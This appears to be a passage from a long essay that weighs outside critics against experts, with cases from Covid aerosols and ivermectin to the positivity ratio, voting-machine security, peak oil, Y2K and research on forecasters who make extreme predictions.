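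*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the WHO's error about COVID-19 back to 1910. For most of history, people had blamed disease on bad air. John Snow, an outsider to public health, argued in 1854 that cholera spread through water, and London's Board of Health rejected his explanation. After scientists accepted germ theory, the American health official Charles Chapin argued in 1910 that infection through the air was very unlikely, and his view became the new orthodoxy. Outsiders were right both in 1854, when they denied that cholera spread through the air, and in 2020, when they argued that COVID-19 did.

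The WHO changed its position slowly. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020, said in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and used the word "airborne" on one web page in December 2021. Jimenez and Marr took part in this dispute, so their account is not neutral. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (March 2026) also found that Britain's first infection-control guidance was flawed because it had not considered how much the virus spread through aerosols.

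In 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) and four public health agencies agreed on new terms in the *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air*. "Airborne" now covers inhaling infectious particles at short or long range, with no cut-off between droplets and aerosols. Six of the 23 people who wrote the 2022 history served on the consultation group, and one of them, Yuguo Li, co-chaired it. The WHO said it would need more research before changing its guidance on protection.

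The promoters of ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasitic worms, also accused the health authorities of ignoring evidence. The best known were the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance, led by the intensive-care doctors Pierre Kory and Paul Marik. The group's early record was good. In spring 2020 it recommended steroids for severe Covid while the WHO advised against routine use, and that June Britain's RECOVERY trial found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

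In December 2020 Kory told a US Senate committee that people who took ivermectin would not get sick. The drug had killed the virus in a laboratory dish, though at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in the body. Several small trials had also reported large benefits. One of the most striking was from Egypt. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found copied text and impossible patient records in that study, and the website that had posted the paper withdrew it in July 2021.

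The large randomised trials of ivermectin were disappointing. In Brazil's TOGETHER trial, 14.7% of 679 patients on ivermectin went to hospital or needed long emergency care, compared with 16.3% of 679 on a placebo, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the American ACTIV-6 trial of about 1,600 people, the typical patient recovered in 12 days with ivermectin and 13 without. Britain's PRINCIPLE trial found that people taking the drug reported recovering about two days sooner, but they knew what they were taking, and there was no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

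Kory and Marik were better qualified to treat Covid patients than most of the aerosol scientists were. They kept promoting ivermectin after large trials found no meaningful benefit, even though a large trial had proved them right about steroids.

### What rationalists said about Covid in early 2020

The rationalist community is a group of bloggers and readers, centred on the website LessWrong, who try to reason better about uncertain questions. It overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. Its members often say they saw the danger of Covid early, and their dated posts support part of this claim.

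On 27 February 2020, Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, which urged readers to prepare for COVID-19 and argued that people were staying calm mainly because everyone around them looked calm. The United States then had about 60 known cases. On 23 March, in *Face Masks*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the trials and concluded that masks probably gave their wearers some protection. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not recommend face coverings for the public until 3 April.

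The rationalists were ahead of most politicians and journalists, but not of the specialists. Two days before Falkovich's post, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned Americans that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. A day earlier, The Atlantic reported a prediction by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch that 40% to 70% of the world's people would catch the virus within a year.

Professional generalists did worse than either group. According to Alexander's *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020), superforecasters on 20 February gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later. It did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.94.

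The rationalists' practical advice was mixed. A LessWrong thread from late February recommended putting copper tape on frequently touched surfaces. The tape guarded against only a minor route of infection, and the WHO was making a similar mistake.

### The positivity ratio

In 2005 Barbara Fredrickson, a leading psychologist, and Marcial Losada, who had run a business research laboratory, claimed that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They applied this range to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Other scholars had cited their paper 322 times by April 2013.

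Nick Brown came across the ratio in his fifties, as a part-time master's student at the University of East London. He doubted the mathematics and asked Alan Sokal, a physicist famous for tricking a journal into publishing a nonsense article, to check it. The psychologist Harris Friedman joined them.

Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced the number to its source. Losada had recorded what 60 business teams said in meetings, then run computer simulations of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a heated fluid. In these equations, $r$ measures how strongly the fluid tends to circulate, and the motion becomes chaotic when $r$ exceeds a critical value. Losada set $r$ equal to the number of connections within a team, but published no data showing that the teams' emotions followed the equations.

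The critical value depends on two constants, $\sigma$ and $b$:

$$r_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sigma(\sigma+b+3)}{\sigma-b-1}$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 8/3$, this gives 24.7368. Losada and a colleague had also devised a formula to turn $r$ into a ratio of positive to negative emotions:

$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{r-i-1}{b} = \frac{24.7368-16-1}{8/3} = 2.9013$$

Here $i$ is 16, the simulation's starting value, which doesn't affect the system's long-run behavior. Starting at 10 would make the magic ratio 5.15. The constants were equally arbitrary, since another scientist had picked 10 for $\sigma$ in 1962 for convenience. Brown and colleagues joked that if humans had eight fingers on each hand, he might have picked 16, which would make the ratio 4.17.

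The journal withdrew the mathematical model in 2013. Fredrickson accepted this but defended the broader idea that higher ratios, up to a point, go with flourishing. Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied to her defence in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014). Refuting the 2.9013 figure does not show that positive emotions are unimportant.

Brown had no standing in psychology, but he recognized what he couldn't check himself and found someone to check it. His case resembles Markopolos's because the paper's own formula was enough to disprove the claim.

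### Data sleuths

Brown and James Heathers, another researcher, later developed a simple test for errors in reported averages. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.27 is impossible. In *The GRIM Test* (2016), they applied it to 71 psychology papers with enough detail to check, and about half contained at least one impossible average. Some of these were probably typing errors.

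Professors do some of this work too. The three who write the blog Data Colada published evidence in 2023 that someone had altered data in papers by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who studied honesty. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing.

Sholto David, a biologist working from his home in Wales, found duplicated images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. In December 2025 the institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle a US government case that he had started, and his share was about $2.6 million. Like the healthcare whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' study, he could claim a reward, but most sleuths are unpaid.

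Sleuths who study thousands of papers at once have found organised fraud. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025) that the output of suspected "paper mills", businesses that sell fake papers, was doubling every year and a half. The total number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years.

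Outsiders can only check what researchers share. SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, examined 600 social science papers and found data available for only 24% of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Researchers got exactly the published result for 77% of papers when they re-ran the analysis with the original data and code, but for only 11% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. Nobody keeps a full count of accusations against honest scientists.

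### Credentials and methods

| Critics | Credentials | Use of the field's methods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS treatment activists | None in medicine | Learned trial design | Improved the trials, too hopeful about AZT |
| Duesberg | Leading virologist | Expert in the laboratory, rejected the population studies | Wrong |
| Aerosol scientists | Professors in neighbouring fields | Published measurements of particles in air | Right |
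| Ivermectin promoters | Intensive-care doctors | Relied on small trials, rejected large ones | Right about steroids, wrong about ivermectin |
| Brown | Part-time student | Checked the equations with a physicist | Right |

Credentials would have been a poor guide to these disputes, since two of the best-qualified critics were wrong. Whether a critic had learned the field's methods is a better guide, but an imperfect one. Duesberg had mastered virology, but the evidence against him came mostly from comparing infected and uninfected people. Judging who used the methods properly is also easier once the outcome is known. In December 2020, Kory could have seemed to be using them properly because he cited a long list of trials.

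### Predicting which findings will replicate

A fairer test would have experts and outsiders judge the same scientific claims before anyone knew the answers. Psychologists and economists have run tests like this since 2012, asking people to predict whether researchers who repeat a published experiment will get the same result.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four studies in which forecasters, mostly academics, predicted whether a total of 103 findings would replicate. The forecasters answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market, where a price above 50% counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate. The average market price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

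*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* tested whether 233 people without a psychology PhD could predict which of 27 findings would replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners with people more experienced in judging research. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* tested a prediction market and a method based on structured group discussion for SCORE.

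| Forecasters | Replications | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Academics, market | 103 | 73% |
| Academics, survey | 103 | 66% |
| Laypeople, given a short description | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople, also told how strong the evidence was | 27 | 67% |
| Experienced participants, Covid preprints | 29 | 61% |
| Beginners, Covid preprints | 29 | 69% |
| SCORE market | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE discussion groups | 37 | 68% |

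The academics did considerably better than the laypeople, as far as the overlapping questions can show. The two groups seem close because the laypeople's questions were easier. All 27 findings they judged came from two of the four projects that Gordon and colleagues combined. On those two projects, the academics correctly predicted 36 of 45 findings (80%) in markets and 34 (76%) in surveys.

The gap between beginners and experienced participants could easily be due to chance, and neither group specialised in the subjects of the preprints. Marcoci and colleagues also describe a study in which cancer researchers, who averaged about 90 papers, predicted whether five mouse experiments would replicate. None of them replicated, and the researchers were right only 30% of the time.

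Academics were too optimistic again in a more recent test of 28 classic psychology findings. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that traders in a prediction market expected 70% of the findings to replicate, but only 57% did. People with or without degrees will probably make the same mistake if they trust a result because a good journal published it.

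Much of the information useful for predicting replication is in the original paper's statistics. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) used predictive power, a standard statistical measure, to forecast 70 replications that academics had also bet on in prediction markets. The formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220, neither much better than always predicting 50%. The laypeople's accuracy rose from 59% to 67% when researchers gave them a single number for the strength of the original evidence and explained how to read it.

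## How often have outside warnings about technologies proved right?

It can take decades to learn whether a warning about a technology was right, and if people act on the warning, the predicted harm may never appear. Nobody keeps a full record of such warnings, so the evidence consists of some well-documented cases and two attempts at a count.

### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that began at MIT in 1969, asked what would happen if a large pipe broke in a nuclear power station. Most American reactors use water under high pressure to carry heat away from the fuel. If the largest pipe broke, most of the water would escape as steam in under a minute. The chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive fuel would keep giving off heat, at first about 7% of the reactor's full power, or 210 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of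 heat. Without water to carry this heat away, the metal tubes around the fuel would soon be hot enough to react with steam, which releases still more heat, and the core could melt.

Emergency cooling systems pump in fresh water to prevent this. The group claimed that nobody had shown these systems would work, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on computer models and small experiments. It did not claim that a pipe was about to break.

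One of those experiments had gone badly. Around the start of 1971, engineers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let its cooling water escape and then injected the emergency water. According to a short history by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so this was weak evidence that real systems would fail. But the AEC had also delayed a larger test with a nuclear core and moved money from safety research to a new type of reactor.

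The AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the case for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describe the sides as unequal. The AEC's staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and 18 utility companies faced sixty citizens' groups, with the Union as their technical arm, before a board of AEC employees. Kendall came from a neighbouring field, as a particle physicist at MIT. Some of the most damaging testimony came from engineers at the government's own laboratories, at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, who also doubted the assumptions behind the official rules. The outsiders helped by questioning these insider dissenters in public. In December 1973 the AEC tightened its rules, lowering the maximum fuel tube temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

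The group and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, next said that the AEC's study of how likely accidents were seriously underestimated the hazards, as Gruss (1974) reported in the Harvard Crimson article *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

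The accident matched the warning in that a reactor lost its cooling water and officials had been too confident, but the cause was different. Water leaked out slowly through a valve that had stuck open, not through a large broken pipe. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water, and cut the flow. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

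According to Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, the official study had put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. By 1979 American power reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years. One such accident was to be expected by then at the highest estimate, but the chance was only one or two per cent at the lowest. The accident is therefore evidence against the low estimates but is consistent with the high ones.

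The narrower claim about pipe breaks now looks too pessimistic. The Idaho engineers finally began their larger test with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. In 1988 the regulator allowed less cautious calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists was right that the AEC had not proved its case, but that did not mean the systems would fail.

### Voting machines

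In early 2003 Bev Harris, a writer and publicist from Washington state, found the source code for Diebold voting machines on an unprotected company server. She was not a computer scientist, but once the code was public, specialists could read it.

*Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004), first released in July 2003, reported security flaws in a Diebold touchscreen voting machine. Voters unlocked the machine with a smart card that was supposed to work once. The machine had no secure way to tell a real card from a homemade one, so a voter with modest technical skill could make cards and vote repeatedly. The programmers had also written a single encryption key into the code, so anyone who learned it could read or alter records on every machine that used it. Diebold replied that the software was about a year old and that an independent testing group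 had certified it.

Harris's organisation then arranged a test in Leon County, Florida, in 2005. The Finnish programmer Harri Hursti altered the memory card of a paper-ballot scanner, which then reported a false result. California asked its own experts to check. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006), in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, confirmed that Hursti's attack worked and found further bugs. They also found that the testing authorities had not thoroughly reviewed this part of the code, which weakens Diebold's appeal to certification. Other researchers later built software that could steal votes on a touchscreen machine with little risk of detection.

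*Black Box Voting*, by Bev Harris, is subtitled *Ballot Tampering in the 21st Century*, and after the 2004 presidential election her organisation claimed that fraud had occurred through electronic voting machines. No investigation has shown that tampered machines changed the result of that election. In New Hampshire, Ralph Nader's campaign asked for a hand recount of paper ballots from 11 wards where Diebold scanners had counted the votes, and the totals barely changed.

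The activists were right that someone could tamper with the voting machines, and specialists could confirm this from the code. The claim that someone had tampered with them needed separate evidence, such as a recount that disagreed with the machine count. Without paper records, that evidence was impossible to collect, which was a good reason to use paper but not evidence of fraud. Most states have since returned to paper ballots or paper records.

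### Peak oil

The Oil Drum was the closest match to the housing blogs, but its contributors' forecasts of an early peak in oil production failed, mainly because of one assumption in the method many of them used.

The method came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. In 1956 he forecast that oil production in most of the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. Hubbert's followers assumed that yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve:

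$$P = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

Here $P$ is production in a given year, $Q$ is all the oil produced so far, $U$ is all the oil that anyone will ever produce, and $k$ sets the speed of growth. Dividing both sides by $Q$ gives a straight line:

$$\frac{P}{Q} = k - \frac{k}{U}\,Q$$

An analyst can plot $P/Q$, annual oil production divided by cumulative production, against $Q$ for past years and extend a line through the points until it reaches zero. The value of $Q$ there is $U$, the total that will ever be produced. Production peaks when $Q$ is half of $U$. Kenneth Deffeyes put $U$ at about two trillion barrels and dated the peak to late 2005, when the world had used about one trillion.

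The curve also predicts the decline after the peak. With $U$ at two trillion barrels and peak production at 73.7 million barrels a day, it implies about 56 million barrels a day in 2025, but the world produced 85.76 million. The forecast is also very sensitive to $U$. If $U$ is three trillion barrels, the same production in 2005 gives a peak around 2022, 17 years later.

$U$ depends on what companies can extract at a profit, so it was a mistake to assume that geology fixes it and that past production can reveal it. The high prices that Staniford pointed to and better ways of drilling and fracturing shale raised American production from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, well above the 1970 peak that had made Hubbert famous.

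The oil investor T. Boone Pickens made the same mistake as the bloggers, despite having spent his career in the industry. In May 2005, Econbrowser recalled, he said he didn't believe the world could produce more than 84 million barrels a day. On that broader measure, world supply was 105.4 million barrels a day in October 2026.

The bloggers' forecast of flat oil production was fairly accurate outside the United States between 2005 and 2014. Do the Math's *Peak What?* (2015), by a physicist who had written about peak oil, separated American production from the rest. Almost all the growth in world crude production over that period came from the United States, and a forecast of world production has to include it.

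When The Oil Drum announced in 2013 that it would close, critics treated this as an admission of defeat. Outside the Beltway's *“Peak Oil” Blog Signing Off* concluded that the doomsayers had been wrong again. The site's editors blamed the closure on a shortage of good articles. Mackenzie (2013), in *Has peak oil peaked?*, also disagreed with the critics' account, and pointed out that in a 2009 survey more than a quarter of the site's readers did not believe that resources would limit economic growth. Such disagreement is a good sign in a community, but the forecast still failed.

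### Ehrlich's bet with Simon

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer than that. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it and let his opponent choose the resources.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay. By 1990 all five were cheaper, and Ehrlich owed $576.07, about 58% of the basket's original $1,000 value. Donella Meadows, lead writer of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, reports that Ehrlich was unrepentant and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire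 State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor.

Ehrlich was unlucky in his dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks. A recession followed, and in 1985 the international agreement that propped up the price of tin collapsed. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, checked prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, written from Simon's side, found that he would have won in 61.2% of 98 ten-year periods, with an average return of 10.5%.

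The 98 periods overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the period from 1951 to 1961. Only about ten of the periods are separate decades, and someone with even odds would win at least six out of ten 38% of the time by chance. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a calculation by the data researcher Hannah Ritchie covering 1900 to 2022. She found that prices swung widely within decades but ended not much different from where they started.

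Neither Simon nor Ehrlich had found a reliable way to forecast metal prices over a decade. Simon's broader view has still held up better, because world consumption of these metals grew enormously over the century without making them much more expensive. Ehrlich would have expected a clear upward trend in prices. His famine forecast was a better test of his warning because it did not depend on metal prices.

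### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Some scientists and campaigners have warned since the 1990s that radio waves from mobile phones cause brain tumours. The concern was reasonable at first, since people hold a transmitter against their heads for hours. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, classified this radiation as "possibly carcinogenic". According to *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, the agency relied mainly on one study that followed phone users over time and five that compared people with and without tumours.

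The second kind of study has the well-known weakness of relying on patients' memories. Researchers ask people with brain tumours how much they used a phone years ago, and on which side of the head. Patients looking for an explanation may overestimate their use, especially on the side where the tumour grew, which can make phones look dangerous even if they are harmless.

In 2017 *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* applied nine standard considerations for judging whether a link is causal, and concluded that radiation from these phones causes glioma, a type of brain cancer. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a later review of human studies for the WHO by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, found with moderate certainty that using a mobile phone probably does not increase the risk of brain tumours. A later study that followed more than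 250,000 people also found no increase. Researchers in such studies record phone use before anyone falls ill, so patients' memories can't distort the result.

Cancer registries provide an independent check on whether mobile phones cause brain cancer. Almost everyone now uses a phone, so even a fairly small added risk should produce extra cases, but brain cancer rates in Australia have not risen in the past 20 years.

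The alarm about electromagnetic fields has nevertheless gained official support. In September 2026 the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked the public for evidence, including stories from people who believed that devices had harmed them. Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, quotes the bioengineer Kenneth Foster, who expects many alarming anecdotes that reveal little. Foster also says that many studies in this field are small and prone to bias. Such anecdotes and studies will always give people who want to keep the alarm going something new to cite.

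### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 and get 39, but in 2000 it would subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. Banks, power companies and hospitals used such programs, and nobody knew how many would fail at once.

Programmers warned that the Y2K bug would make many business systems miscalculate dates unless someone fixed them. Some governments feared that failures would spread from one system to another, and a few people stored food and expected civilisation to collapse. The world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. According to Quiggin's *Y2K*, everyone then claimed victory. Those who had dismissed the problem said they had been right, those who had fixed it took the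 credit, and some remaining doomsayers said that the system had collapsed and the authorities were hiding it.

The lack of a disaster doesn't settle whether the programmers were right about Y2K, because they forecast what would happen without repairs. But some countries and companies had done little to prepare. Before the date, governments warned travellers to avoid Italy and Russia and withdrew some embassy staff, yet those countries had no disaster either. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected.

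Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the repairs to fire insurance and said that companies that had skipped them were lucky. He added that many date errors had occurred but earlier work had kept them isolated. The Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* makes the stronger argument that many other countries relied less on computers than the United States did. Those countries may also have benefited from other people's repairs, since a company in Milan could buy software that its American maker had already corrected.

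The comparison between prepared and unprepared countries is better evidence about the last dollars spent on the millennium bug than about the first. Fixing a bank's main system was probably worth the money, since The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* describes a massive rewriting of software that engineers tested before certifying it. Checking every small firm's equipment probably wasn't. The programmers' limited claim holds up, but the forecast that unprepared countries would suffer badly was wrong. Nobody knows how bad things would have been if no one had done anything.

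### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings* examined how often governments had acted against dangers that turned out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases, mostly from a few books, that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the feared risk did not exist. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

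| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three accepted cases were southern corn leaf blight (a crop disease), the sweetener saccharin, and irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are few compared with dangers that governments ignored for too long.

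In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the criteria could make nonexistent risks count as real. One criterion treated a company's contamination of its own product as proof of a real risk, and another treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Some entries support his objection, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the list counts as a real risk although American regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

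Counting only alarms that led a government to act also excludes some obvious false alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, and frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If someone repeated the exercise today, mobile phones might move from "uncertain" to "alarm without regulation", and the number of false alarms would stay at four.

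The count also doesn't measure how often outsiders are right, because it began with alarms that critics had already called false, and many of those alarms came from officials. In 1976, scientists at the Center for Disease Control feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, and the government vaccinated 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but by mid-December the agency had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. The outsiders who proved right were the few critics, including Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, who had said beforehand that everyone was being too alarmist.

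The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample: 31 public controversies over technologies between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed in the 1970s. He judged the warnings a generation later. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid. The list contains only warnings that became public issues, so the rate for all warnings may be quite different.

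Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those that reached the news through government officials or citizen groups. Warnings that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares were less likely to be true. The amount of publicity made no difference. With only 31 cases, these patterns are uncertain, but they are some reason to give an outside group's alarm less weight at first than a laboratory's.

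Rachel Carson had some scientific training but wrote *Silent Spring* (1962), her warning about DDT and other pesticides, as a journalist and private citizen. Later research confirmed that DDT harmed birds by thinning their eggshells. The evidence that it causes cancer in people is weaker, and the WHO's cancer agency rated it only "probably carcinogenic" in 2015.

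## Does one correct prediction show good judgment?

The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning of the housing crash. In October 2008 he predicted that the government would have to close the financial markets for a week or two, but they stayed open. In January 2009 he expected oil to cost less than $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115. Discussing this record on Econlib (2011), Arnold Kling compared Roubini to a bridge player who deliberately bids differently from everyone else with the same cards. The tactic loses on average but sometimes produces a spectacular score.

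### Why lucky forecasters look wise

People usually look for good forecasters after a dramatic event by asking who predicted it. Selecting people by outcome hides their wrong predictions, as well as similar people whose warnings proved wrong.

The journalist Dan Gardner uses an octopus to show that correct predictions can come from luck in *What we can learn from Paul the octopus*. Paul lived in a German aquarium and picked the winners of eight matches in a row during the 2010 football World Cup. The chance of calling eight coin tosses correctly is 1 in 256, so if 1,000 pundits had guessed at random, about four would have matched him. A journalist who interviewed only those four would hear plausible explanations for their success, even though they had all guessed.

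### Denrell and Fang's model

The business school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who takes the base rate into account seldom predicts one. Someone who reacts strongly to every hint predicts many, and so correctly predicts more of the ones that happen.

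In a made-up example, 20 of every 1,000 local housing markets crash in a given year. A warning sign, such as a jump in unsold homes, appears in 16 of those 20, but also in 98 of the 980 markets that don't crash. So 16 of the 114 markets with the sign crash, or 14%. A forecaster who sees the sign and announces a crash, instead of giving a 14% chance of one, is overreacting.

| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
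|---|---|---|
| Forecast where the sign appears | 14% | 100% |
| Forecast everywhere else | 0.5% | 0% |
| Crashes correctly announced | 0 | 16 |
| False alarms | 0 | 98 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0.102 |

The overreacting forecaster has all 16 famous successes but a score almost six times as bad. Real forecasters overreact to different degrees, so careful people sometimes predict extreme events too. Still, as Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions.

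### The experiments and the Wall Street Journal forecasts

The results of two laboratory experiments by Denrell and Fang fitted their model. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes. He also said that the wild predictions came from people with more tolerance for risk and for being non-conformist, according to Warwick Business School, where he taught.

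Denrell and Fang then looked at professional economists, whose forecasts of interest rates and inflation the Wall Street Journal collects and publishes. They counted a correct extreme call when both the forecast and the outcome were more than 20% away from the panel's average prediction. The economist with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

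Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when most of his fellow panelists expected it to be low. He said the idea came from visiting a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. His prediction is a good example of a bold forecast based on weak evidence, although three rounds are too few to judge any forecaster.

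A reviewer on Daily Speculations complained that Denrell and Fang's data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The reviewer also questioned their measure. Denrell and Fang reported a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme calls and average error, but someone whose forecasts are often far from the average forecast will make large errors whenever the outcome is close to that average. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how they defined an extreme call.

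Denrell and Fang could reply that this is how bold forecasters end up with bad records, but that holds only if the average forecast is usually close to the truth. Those three years contained no financial crisis, and pessimists might have done much better in a study that included 2008. The finding about the economist with six correct calls is also about only one person.

Forecasters may make extreme predictions for reasons other than poor judgment. Denrell chose the newspaper's panel partly because he thought its members had no incentive to shade their predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same panel and cited research suggesting that professionals may gain from being more extreme than accuracy requires. A forecaster who wants attention may publish a prediction while knowing it has only a 14% chance of coming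 true. Whether the cause is poor judgment or a desire for attention, the published prediction is a poor guide to what will happen.

### When a bold success does count

The result depends on the evidence being weak. Suppose the warning sign still appears in 16 of the 20 markets that crash, but in only 2 of the markets that don't, instead of 98. A crash then follows the sign 16 times out of 18, or 89% of the time, so the careful forecaster also predicts one. A bold prediction based on evidence this strong is not a sign of overreaction.

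Critics sometimes have strong evidence because they hold private information, as the Financial Times reporters did when a whistleblower gave them documents about Wirecard. Markopolos had only public figures on Madoff, but he had done a calculation that others had not. In cases like these, the majority may be misreading the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. The person who departs furthest from the consensus is therefore probably wrong when the evidence is weak, but may well be right when it is strong.

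Denrell's result also matters much less when a forecaster has a long scored record, because the false alarms are visible. In the example above, the overreacting forecaster's predictions for 100 markets would include, on average, about ten false alarms and one or two successes. A careful forecaster's record, like McBride's, would also show cases where the forecaster declined to raise an alarm.

Denrell told the Harvard Business Review that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. This is too strong as a general rule, because how much such predictions show about competence depends on how often incompetent people get the same ones right.

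### How often bold long-range forecasts come true

A bold prediction about the distant future is easier to judge if we know how often such predictions come true. Two attempts to measure this gave very different answers.

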